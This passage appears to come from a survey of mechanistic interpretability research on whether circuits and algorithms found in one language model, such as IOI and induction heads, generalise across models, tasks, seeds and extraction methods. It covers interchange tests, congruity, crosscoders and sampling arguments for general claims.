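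The studies agree that findings about particular heads generalise poorly. Heads changed roles during the training of one Pythia model, and in Xu's and Anand and colleagues' experiments, the sets of heads that did the most damage when disabled differed between models. Simple functions are more consistent. Xu reports that a few induction heads were necessary for induction in every model tested. However, the three largest models scored only 1% to 5% on that test even with all their heads intact, so this result needs repeating on an easier version.

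The main disagreement is about IOI. Tigges and colleagues found that the same steps explained much of the effect in several Pythia models, while Xu found that a different type of head mattered most in each of three families. Differences between families could explain this, but the two studies also seem to disagree about Pythia. Tigges and colleagues found that name movers and copy-suppression heads supplied most of the direct effect in Pythia models both smaller and larger than 1 billion parameters, but Xu found that the candidate name movers in Pythia 1B reduced accuracy.

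Much of this conflict probably comes from differences in method. Tigges and colleagues counted a head as a name mover only if it copied names and helped with the task, while Xu required only that it attend to the correct name. Xu's inhibition candidates attend from the final position to the repeated name, as do copy-suppression heads, so they may include both types. When Xu removed the name-mover and inhibition candidates together, Pythia gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one, which fits Tigges and colleagues' account of the last steps. Tigges and colleagues did not measure the previous-token heads that had a large effect in Xu's test.

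Differences in method can't explain all the differences in results, because Xu used the same procedure in all three models and got different results. But the procedure may not have selected equivalent heads in each model. Running Tigges and colleagues' tests on OLMo and OLMoE would show whether those models use the same steps as Pythia. Repeating Xu's ablations on several seeds of one model would show how much variation to expect without a change of model family.

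## Testing whether two models run the same algorithm

Two models can give the same answers and still use different algorithms. Suppose a model reads three numbers from 1 to 3 and has to decide whether each number appears exactly once. It could sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, 3, or it could look for a number that appears twice. Both methods accept [3, 1, 2] and reject [1, 2, 2], so accuracy can't show which one the model uses.

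Matching heads is also not enough to tell whether two models run the same algorithm. Heads with the same functions can carry out different algorithms, and the same algorithm can be carried out by heads with different functions, as in the toy name circuits in the first section.

An algorithm consists of intermediate values and rules for calculating each from the inputs or earlier values. To show that a model runs a particular algorithm, researchers have to find where it stores those values and check that its later steps use them according to the rules.

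### Causal abstraction and interchange tests

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when an algorithm correctly describes a network. The researcher writes an algorithm with named variables and proposes an alignment, which translates groups of activations into values of those variables. Running the network and translating its activations must give the same values as running the algorithm. This must also hold after the researcher changes a variable in the algorithm and makes the matching change to the network's activations.

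An interchange test checks the second requirement. The researcher runs the network on a base input, but replaces the activations for one variable with those from a source input. The algorithm's output after the same swap is the prediction. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs on which the network's output matches it:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P} \mathbb{1}\big[N_{Z\leftarrow s}(b) = A_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

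Here $P$ is the set of pairs $(b, s)$ of base and source inputs. $N_{Z\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on $b$ with activations $Z$ set to their values on $s$, and $A_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on $b$ with variable $V$ set to its value on $s$.

A simple example is the XOR task, which is to output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm calculates whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), then outputs 1 if OR is true and AND is false. A network with two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \max(0, x+y)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x+y-1)$, could solve the task by calculating $h_1 - 2h_2$ and outputting 1 if the result is positive.

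| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The proposed alignment is that OR is true when $h_1$ is positive and AND is true when $h_2$ is positive. One test of the claim about AND uses (1, 1) as the base and (0, 1) as the source. The algorithm keeps the base's value for OR (true) and takes the source's value for AND (false), so it predicts an output of 1. In the network, $h_1$ stays at 2 and $h_2$ changes from 1 to 0. The result is 2, so the network outputs 1 as predicted. The other 15 pairs also match, as do all 16 when the researcher swaps OR instead, so the IIA is 1 for both variables.

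The test can also reject an algorithm. Another way to solve XOR is to calculate "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1", then output 1 if either is true. If the base is (0, 0), replacing the first variable should give 1 when the source is (1, 0) and 0 when it is (0, 1). But the hidden neurons have the same values for both sources, so the network gives the same output for both, and this algorithm fails under every alignment with these neurons.

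A third algorithm counts the ones and outputs 1 if the count is exactly one. It passes the interchange test if the alignment maps the count to both neurons together, because swapping both transfers the source's count. This algorithm is compatible with the one that uses OR and AND, since those two values determine the count, but more than one description can therefore pass an interchange test.

The result also depends on which alignments the researcher allows. Researchers often study language models with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find directions in the activations that behave like a chosen variable. They usually allow only linear alignments. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if this limit is removed. They also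 argue that researchers have no principled way to decide how complex an alignment may be. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. Allowing only linear alignments is therefore a reasonable default, but a failed linear search doesn't prove that a model lacks the variable.

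### How many explanations pass the same tests?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria. They trained networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example is a network that solves XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible circuit as a separate network and kept those that solved XOR perfectly. They then listed every way of labelling a circuit's neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in total. In the algorithm-first search, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for alignments with an IIA of 1. They found such alignments for both algorithms, 159 in total.

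Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, so these totals don't mean that the network could be running more than 45,000 algorithms. The 159 alignments are a more serious problem than the circuit-first labels because they have to predict the effects of swaps, while the labels only have to fit the activations, and especially since the 159 include perfect alignments for both algorithms.

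When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid alignment, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds, because the researchers searched only the sparser circuits.

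Two models may work differently even if algorithm A passes an alignment test in both. If one researcher finds algorithm A in the first model and another finds algorithm B in the second, that doesn't show that the models differ, because both algorithms might pass in both. A fair comparison would test every candidate algorithm in every model with the same kinds of alignment.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies to their result. One is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets researchers predict and control the network. That may be enough for editing a model, but not for finding out whether two models share an algorithm. Another is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this didn't narrow the explanations to one, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an algorithm. They find it more promising to require an explanation to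 pass several different kinds of test, or to use stricter versions of causal abstraction, which would have to account for all of a network's states and justify leaving out any component.

The problem might also be smaller in language models, which have to use the same components for many tasks. The experiments give this some support, since networks trained on more logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped being significant after four gates. However, a search of just the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones found 3,209 valid circuits. No one can search a language model exhaustively, so it is unknown how many algorithms would pass the same test there.

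### Group operations as a test of universality

Small networks also provided an early test of the universality hypothesis. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine elements of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members to give a member of the set. Examples of such rules are adding hours on a clock and performing one rearrangement of five objects after another. In the second case, the network had to name which of the 120 possible rearrangements results from performing any two in sequence.

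In the proposed algorithm, the networks use representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour can be a rotation of 30°. Adding 9 and 5 then means combining rotations of 270° and 150°. The total, 420°, is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. If $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for element $a$, the algorithm works as follows.

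1. Convert the inputs $a$ and $b$ to $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply the matrices to get $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$.
3. Give each possible answer $c$ the logit $\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$, where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

The logit is highest when $c$ is the right answer, because the two matrices then cancel out. For the clock, it equals $2\cos\big(30^\circ(a+b-c)\big)$.

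In a network trained on permutations of five objects, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and removing the rest did not increase the loss. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the larger matrix product made the network perform worse than guessing.

Chughtai and colleagues then examined seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds for each combination. They concluded that every network used some version of the algorithm. But a group has several representations, and networks that differed only in seed could learn different representations, a different number of them, or the same ones in a different order. They took this as evidence for weak universality, in which models share general principles, and against strong universality, in which models share specific features and circuits.

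Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same design in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found a different algorithm. In their account, a neuron might test whether two rearrangements together move object 1 to position 5. If the first moves object 1 to position 3, the second must move whatever is in position 3 to position 5. The neuron receives two numbers. One depends on where the first rearrangement puts object 1, and the other depends on which position the second moves to position 5. The numbers cancel only if those positions match. With enough such neurons, the network can identify the final order without multiplying any matrices.

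They found this pattern in over 99% of the neurons across 228 networks, but found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number. They also proved that their algorithm would produce the correlations between logits and representations that Chughtai and colleagues had observed. Replacing the networks' activation function with the absolute value lowered the loss. This is consistent with neurons that test whether two numbers cancel, but the matrix account doesn't predict it.

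*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) continued the dispute by proposing a more detailed account that includes the patterns from both earlier papers. Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not be using the algorithm Stander and colleagues had proposed, and found effects in the same direction. The interventions therefore gave only weak evidence for that algorithm.

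As a stricter test, Wu and colleagues turned each account into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without running every input. An account that misses something important should give a poor guarantee. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, while the earlier algorithm guaranteed nothing for any of them. A poor guarantee doesn't prove an account wrong, because the translation into a program may be too cautious. But poor guarantees led the researchers to networks that did not fit their account, and they claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined.

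Chughtai and colleagues were surprised that networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. Wu and colleagues' account also makes this difference look less arbitrary, since it says a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and at least 100 for the rare one.

Whether these networks share an algorithm still depends on how detailed the comparison is. All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had both patterns described earlier, but only about half fitted the fuller account. The same issue arises with networks trained on modular addition (addition on a clock), which earlier research had divided into "clock" and "pizza" types. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both types run the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder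 theorem, despite their low-level differences.

### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to detect a shared algorithm without first identifying it. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. No one can list all those models, so their score, congruity, uses a sample of them.

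1. Find components in each model that don't affect its performance on the task. Altering them produces variants that should still run the same algorithm.
2. Take two variants of each model and record their hidden activations on the same prompts.
3. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one variant's activations into another's. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ contain the activations of two variants, the distance between them is

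$$d(H_1,H_2) = \max\Big(\min_{A}\lVert AH_1 - H_2\rVert,\ \min_{B}\lVert H_1 - BH_2\rVert\Big)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are matrices that can't lengthen any vector.

4. Score 1 if a variant of the first model is at least as close to the other variant of that model as to a variant of the second model, and 0 otherwise. Do the same starting from the second model.
5. Repeat for $n$ rounds and add up the scores to get $s$. Then

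$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If both models' variants come from the same population, a variant should be equally likely to be closer to either model. About half of the comparisons then score 1, so $s/n$ and congruity are both near 1. If variants are always closer to their own model, $s/n$ is 2 and congruity is 0. For example, if 16 of the 20 comparisons in ten rounds score 1, $s/n$ is 1.6 and congruity is 0.4.

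Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on the task of checking whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms as transformers, four based on sorting and two on counting. For each algorithm, they trained 100 variants with 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 heads per layer and various widths, using a training method that preserves the algorithm's causal structure. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate.

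Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. The 0.43 appears to include comparisons of each sorting algorithm with itself. If those scored close to 1, the average between different sorting algorithms was about 0.24. In either case, different sorting algorithms were, on average, more congruent with each other than with the counting group.

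### Congruity on IOI

Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on IOI. They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of heads outside the IOI circuit with outputs from a prompt with the two names swapped. They measured the distances on 200 sentences.

Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The paper doesn't explicitly say which family each within-family figure describes, but 0.73 appears to be for Pythia and 0.92 for GPT-2. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found similar IOI circuits across sizes within each family and some differences between the families. However, Pythia-160M resembled GPT-2 Medium more than expected, and Pythia-410M resembled GPT-2 small. The researchers suggest that similar name-mover heads might explain these resemblances.

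The result doesn't show that the algorithm caused the difference, because the families also differ in training data and tokenizer, either of which could make their activations less similar on any text. The calibration varied the architecture but didn't include models trained on different text. Measuring congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia on ordinary sentences would help separate these explanations. If it were just as low there, the IOI result would mostly reflect general differences between the families.

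The high scores within families also need explaining. Variants of one model share all their weights and differ only in the outputs of some heads, so we would expect them to be closer to each other than to a model of another size, which would give a congruity near 0. Patching the heads may have changed the activations a lot, or the distance may not discriminate well with so few sentences. Even the smallest models have 768 activations at each position in each layer, so if each sentence supplied only one set of activations, an unrestricted linear transformation could fit 200 sets almost perfectly. The limit on $A$ and $B$ rules out some of these fits, but more sentences would make the test more convincing.

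Another experiment shows why a middling score is hard to interpret. Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 predicting the next word of ordinary text with GPT-2 identifying parts of speech. Congruity across all kinds of token was 0.48, slightly higher than the average within the sorting group, although nobody would say the two tasks use the same algorithm. The researchers therefore used this score as a baseline and relied on differences from it. Congruity was significantly higher for predicting closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which fits their expectation that these predictions depend more on grammar than on meaning.

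### What congruity assumes

Congruity doesn't require a complete or minimal circuit, but researchers have to know which components they can safely alter. Redundancy makes this difficult, because a backup name mover can look irrelevant until other heads are missing. Researchers should therefore check every variant's performance, and preferably whether it still responds to interventions as the original model does.

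The distance also relies on similar algorithms producing activations that a linear transformation can relate. If two models store the same value in differently curved shapes, they may score as different. Allowing more flexible transformations would fix this but could also make unrelated models look alike, a problem similar to the one Sutter and colleagues found with alignments.

Sun and Toneva derive bounds that connect the distance $d$ between two models' representations to the distance $D$ between the sets of possible implementations of their algorithms. In simplified form,

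$$\frac{d - e}{L + 1} \;\le\; D \;\le\; d + \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + e'$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are error terms, and $L$ limits how much a small change in the circuit can change the representations. Each $\kappa$ measures how much the implementations of one algorithm can differ from one another. If the representations differ by much more than the errors, the algorithms must differ too. But similar representations show that the algorithms are similar only if $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are small. They tend to be large for broad descriptions such as "sort the list", which many quite different models could implement.

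Any claim of equivalence also has to specify a level of description. Sun and Toneva prove that without one, any two models with the same outputs count as equivalent. At the broadest level, "read the input and produce the output" describes both. A larger network can also run both models side by side and average their answers, so that each model is a valid description of that network.

The components that researchers choose to alter determine the level at which they test congruity. If they leave whole heads intact, they don't vary the computation inside those heads. This matters for the IOI comparison. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could study Pythia-160M instead of Pythia-2.8B to understand how the larger model performs IOI. But Tigges, Hanna and colleagues found duplicate-token heads in the circuits of larger Pythia models and not in that of Pythia-160M. The smaller model may be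 an adequate guide to the main steps, but not to how the larger model detects a repeated name.

### Feature dictionaries shared between models

Congruity gives one number for a pair of models and doesn't identify what they have in common. A crosscoder can provide more detail. This is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once, so that both use the same list of features. For the same text, it calculates one activity level $f_i$ for each feature and uses these levels to reconstruct both models' activations:

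$$\hat{a}^{(1)} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{(1)}, \qquad \hat{a}^{(2)} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{(2)}$$

Each feature has a direction vector in each model, $d_i^{(1)}$ and $d_i^{(2)}$. If both vectors are long, the models probably share the feature. If one is close to zero, the feature may belong to only one model. Researchers don't have to match heads, give the models common coordinates, or train two separate dictionaries and then match their features, as in the comparison of Pythia with Mamba.

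A model may still have a feature when the crosscoder's direction for it in that model is near zero. Training usually penalises long directions, so the crosscoder may drop a feature from the model in which it is weaker. Two models that share features could also run different algorithms, because they might use the same feature in opposite ways. To test for a shared algorithm, researchers could change the same feature in both models and check whether later activations and outputs change as they would if both models ran that algorithm.

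## Generalising from one task and one model

A test for a shared algorithm covers two models and usually one task. Most circuit papers start with only one model, a few sentence templates, one score and one extraction method. Any broader claim generalises from this sample to a population, and its strength depends on how well the sample represents that population.

### What a circuit paper samples

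Wang and colleagues' study of IOI illustrates the difference between a sample and the population that a general claim would cover.

| Choice | Sample | Population of a general claim |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Completing a sentence with one of two names | Copying the right item from earlier in a text |
| Model | GPT-2 small, from one training run | Transformer language models |
| Template | Sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other | Every sentence that a reader would call the same task |
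| Score | Logit of the right name minus logit of the other name | Any reasonable measure of whether the model gives the right name |
| Extraction method | Path patching with mean ablation | Any sound method of finding the components |

That paper's full title limits its claim to GPT-2 small, but many titles are broader. Merullo and colleagues' title refers to "Transformer Language Models", although their main result comes from comparing two tasks in GPT-2 Medium.

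Méloux and colleagues express the inference about prompts as a formula. Let $S(e, x, \tilde{x})$ be the effect of giving edge $e$ its activation from corrupted prompt $\tilde{x}$ while the model runs on clean prompt $x$. Researchers want to know the edge's average effect over $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of all prompt pairs that represent the behaviour:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[S(e, x, \tilde{x})\big]$$

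A dataset gives an estimate of $\mu_e$. Adding prompts makes the estimate more precise, but if they all share a template, the estimate still applies only to that template. The choice of corrupted prompt changes $\mathcal{D}$ itself. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted GPT-2 small's token embeddings with random noise, the circuit they extracted depended on how strong the noise was.

Templates are hard to sample well because nobody can list them all. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may therefore be unattainable. In one example, they used a circuit extracted from one sentence to push a model towards plural verbs on another sentence, but the model moved towards singular verbs. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. One circuit would then perform the whole task by definition, and the open question would be which sentences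 belong to the task.

There is some evidence that circuit papers word their claims too strongly. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* reports a pilot study in which a language model extracted 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared their wording with what the methods can show. About 53.5% of the claims used stronger wording than the method supports, such as "the circuit" for a set of components found by patching. The average rate was highest, at 64%, in the 16 papers on circuit discovery. Excusing conventional phrases lowered the overall rate to 47%, and the seven language models that repeated the classification agreed only moderately. Because the study rated the strength of causal wording, it doesn't show how often papers generalise too far from one model.

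### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

Researchers can't extend $\mu_e$ to a population of models just by averaging over models as well, because an edge in one model has no fixed counterpart in another. They first have to decide what might recur. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott proposes five axes on which circuits in two models might correspond. His approach comes from neuroscience, where no two brains are identical and researchers classify cells by properties such as gene expression, connections and timing of activity. The claims in the table illustrate the axes, but not all of them are established findings.

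| Axis | What the circuits have in common | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Function | They do the same job | Successor heads occur in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models |
| Position | They occur at a similar absolute or relative depth | Previous-token heads occur about halfway through the layers |
| Development | They form at a similar point in training | Previous-token heads form after about 2 billion tokens |
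| Relation | They interact with other components in the same way | Induction heads occur in the layer after previous-token heads |
| Configuration | Their weights or activations have a similar geometry | Induction heads occupy the same region of weight space |

Trott considers function the only axis on which two circuits must match for researchers to say they do the same thing. Agreement on the other axes makes the match more convincing, and disagreement can be informative. For instance, if two circuits have the same function but form at different times, researchers can look for the difference in design or data that explains the delay.

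Induction heads correspond across models on the first four axes. In a later blog post, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott adds that he knows of no research on whether they also correspond in configuration. Configuration is the hardest axis to test, because "the same region of weight space" has no clear meaning until researchers put the two models into common coordinates.

Trott also suggests that induction heads recur so widely because their function concerns sequences of tokens, the units a language model works with, and directly helps the model predict the next token. The function can also extend from exact repetitions to more abstract matches, which may make it useful for many behaviours. By this reasoning, heads that researchers define by a human category, such as the hypothetical "noun phrase heads" in Trott's post, are less likely to recur in the same form.

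### Previous-token attention in 36 Pythia models

Trott tested two of the axes, development and position, on one of the simplest functions a head can have. He measured attention to the previous token in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine seeds of each. The text came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For head $h$ and a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score is

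$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the attention from token $i$ to the token before it. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1. At each of 16 training checkpoints, Trott recorded the score of the highest-scoring head in each model.

Strong previous-token attention appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in models of all four sizes. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation in the scores. The curves for two models of the same size but different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for two models of different sizes.

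These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that start low and rise once will be strongly correlated. The estimated onset, between 512 and 2,000 steps, is more informative. But Pythia's public checkpoints are far apart at this stage, with none between 512 and 1,000 steps, so the heads could form a few hundred steps apart in two seeds and still have the same estimated onset.

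The layer where the heads formed was less consistent. In the six-layer, 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Across model sizes, there was only some evidence that previous-token attention peaked in the middle layers. Within Pythia, a claim about when these heads form would therefore generalise better than one about where they form.

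Larger models developed previous-token attention earlier and faster, and their best heads reached higher scores. Part of this difference may come from using each model's highest score as the measure, because the smallest model has 24 heads and the largest has 384. The highest of 384 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 24 even if the heads are otherwise alike. Comparing the average of the top few per cent of heads in each model would help to rule this out.

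*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found the same contrast between timing and position in a more complex behaviour, working out the meaning of ambiguous words. Across seeds of Pythia-14M, performance developed in much the same way, but the layer containing the most important heads varied markedly.

Trott's measure shows where heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions. In the later post, he stresses that establishing what the heads do would require causal interventions. He also hopes to extend the work to models trained on other languages and to find out what causes heads to specialise.

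### Objections to looking for general claims

Trott answers several objections, including that interpretability might aim only to describe individual models. He accepts that generalisation would not matter in that case, but argues that the field has usually aimed for more, citing Olah and colleagues' hope for a periodic table of features.

Even if researchers could use automated methods to extract a circuit from every new model, they might still need to generalise. Trott argues that they would need a way to describe how the circuits resemble one another and differ. The noise in current extraction methods strengthens his argument, because researchers could not tell from a large collection of circuits alone which differences are real.

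One objection to Trott's study is that previous-token heads are too simple and the Pythia models too alike. Trott chose an easy case on purpose, reasoning that if generalisation fails there, it is unlikely to work anywhere. That reasoning is sound, but success in an easy case is little evidence of success in harder ones. Xu compared three models with about 1 billion active parameters and found that the most important type of head for a task often changed from model to model, which suggests that results in harder cases will be less consistent.

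The most practical objection is that few developers release several seeds or intermediate checkpoints. Trott agrees and adds that developers build models for particular research or commercial purposes, so the available models don't represent all possible ones. He argues that this makes the question difficult but no less important. Researchers can use Pythia and OLMo 2 to study training, and they don't need checkpoints to study position or relations between components.

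### How many models would be enough?

Trott doesn't say how many models a general claim requires. The calculation below uses only elementary probability, though it is not from any published circuit study.

Suppose a share $q$ of all models lack a circuit. The probability that $n$ independently sampled models all have it is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

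$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Models sampled, all with the circuit | Upper bound on the share that lack it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 59 | 5% |

Finding a circuit in three out of three models is therefore compatible with most models lacking it. At the usual level of confidence, three successes can't rule out that as many as 63% of models lack the circuit, though this doesn't mean that so many probably do. Exceptions weaken the claim further. If nine out of ten tested models have the circuit, the upper bound on the share lacking it is 39%, compared with 26% if all ten have it.

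The formula assumes independent samples, and models from one family are not independent. Pythia models of different sizes have nearly the same architecture, training data, tokenizer and training procedure. If one of these shared factors causes a circuit to form in one model, the circuit will probably form in the whole family. Fine-tuned versions of a model are even less independent because they start from the same weights.

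Survey researchers have a standard correction for samples that come in groups. If each family contributes $m$ models, and $\rho$ is the correlation between models of the same family, the effective number of models is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With four models from each of three families, $n$ is 12, and the bound would be 22% if the models were independent. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the effective number of models is about 3.5 and the bound rises to 57%. If $\rho$ is 1, the twelve models count as three. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for circuits, so these figures only illustrate how much $\rho$ matters.

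The correction also depends on which population the claim is about. For a claim about retrained Pythia models of one size, different seeds are close to independent samples, and nine successes give a bound of 28%. But all 36 of Trott's models together count as little more than one independent sample if the claim is about transformer language models in general. Even models from separate families may not be fully independent, since their developers use similar designs and much of the same web text.

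Extracting a circuit from a hundred resampled datasets can show that it is stable in GPT-2 small, but the sample still contains only one model. Similarly, more prompts from one template don't add to the number of templates. Testing a circuit on 59 templates is feasible, whereas testing it in 59 unrelated models currently isn't. But templates that one researcher writes by changing a few words are no more independent than models from one family.

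### The case for studying one model

Some claims concern only one model. An auditor who wants to know whether a deployed system has a dangerous mechanism doesn't need to know how common it is in other systems. The choice of model then adds no uncertainty, though the prompts, the score and the method still do. One model is also enough to refute a universal claim or to show that a mechanism is possible. For example, Adhikari's two-head model shows that a transformer can solve a symbolic version of IOI without the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small.

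Detailed case studies also help researchers decide what to look for in wider surveys. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues could follow name-mover and copy-suppression heads through the training of several Pythia models because earlier researchers had worked out what those heads do in GPT-2 small. Without such case studies, researchers might have to define heads by attention patterns alone, which often select heads that contribute nothing to the task.

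Relying on a few case studies can bias surveys of attention heads. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of research had focused on three model families: convolutional image models, text models based on BERT, and text models based on GPT. A survey limited to head types from GPT-2 can show whether another model has them, but it can't discover types that GPT-2 doesn't have.

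Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish between transferring a method and transferring a conclusion. Researchers have successfully applied some methods developed for transformers to state space models such as Mamba, but this doesn't mean that those models use the same mechanisms. Most studies examine only transformers, so researchers can't tell from them which findings depend on that architecture. More recent comparisons cover a more varied set of models, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo, but these are all transformers too.

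### A crossed design for comparing circuits

Comparing two published circuits is often uninformative because the studies differ in several ways at once. A crossed design avoids this by combining every task with every model and every extraction method. It needs several templates per task and several seeds per model. Each cell of the resulting table contains the circuits for one combination, extracted at least three times from new prompts.

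Four cells are enough to separate a difference between tasks from a difference between methods.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | A1 | A2 |
| Task B | B1 | B2 |

If one paper studies task A with method 1 (A1) and another studies task B with method 2 (B2), researchers can't tell whether the circuits differ because of the task or the method. With all four combinations, they can measure the difference between tasks by comparing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, and the difference between methods by comparing A1 with A2 and B1 with B2. If the tasks look different under only one method, the conclusion that they differ depends on the method.

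In Li and Subramani's experiments, changing the extraction method altered the component circuits more than changing the task did. Comparing A1 with B2 would therefore probably have made the tasks look far more different than comparing A1 with B1.

Templates need similar care, because two tasks nearly always differ in wording. With a single template for each task, the effect of the task can't be separated from the effect of the wording. With several, researchers can calculate

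$$\text{task gap} = \bar{J}_{\text{same task, different templates}} - \bar{J}_{\text{different tasks}}$$

using the same model, seed and method throughout. Suppose repeated extractions with one template overlap by 0.80, circuits for two templates of the same task by 0.45, and circuits for two tasks by 0.40. Comparing the tasks with the repeated extractions would give a gap of 0.40, but 0.35 of that also appears when only the wording changes. The task gap is 0.05.

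The Jaccard index works only within one model. Researchers comparing models trained from different seeds or from different families have to compare functions and effects, such as whether each model has heads that meet a given definition and how much accuracy it loses without them. The table lists the comparisons and what to report for each.

| What varies | What stays fixed | What the difference reflects | What to report |
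|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from one template | Everything else | Extraction noise | Number of extractions and their average overlap |
| Template | Task, model, seed, method | Wording and noise | Every template, and how well each one's circuit works on the others |
| Method | Task, template, model, seed | Method and noise | Settings, circuit sizes and faithfulness |
| Task | Model, seed, method | Task, wording and noise | Task gap, and cross-task faithfulness in both directions |
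| Seed | Task, templates, model design, method | Training run and noise | Number of seeds with each head type, and the effect of ablating it |
| Model family | Task, templates, method | Family, training run and noise | The same figures for each family, with the full model's accuracy |

A difference between model families is convincing only if it is clearly larger than the difference between seeds of one model. Researchers should also use more than one score for each comparison where they can, because two models can look equally good at a task on one score and far apart on another, as Pythia 1B and OLMoE did on IOI.

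The full design would require 1,080 circuits, covering four tasks with five templates each, three families, three seeds, two methods and three extractions. Researchers could reduce this number by testing the second method on only two tasks in one model, which would still fill the four cells needed to separate the effects of task and method. They would then have to assume that changing the method has a similar effect in the other tasks and models.

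Variation between seeds is harder to measure in large models, because most of them exist in only one version. The best available substitute is to measure it in small Pythia models and treat the result as a rough guide to larger ones. Bali and colleagues found that deeper models had a larger difference between their most and least stable layers, so small models may understate the variation in large ones.

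Some cells will be empty because a model can't do a task. Researchers should report these cells with the model's accuracy instead of dropping the model, since leaving it out would turn a claim about all the models into a claim about those that succeed.
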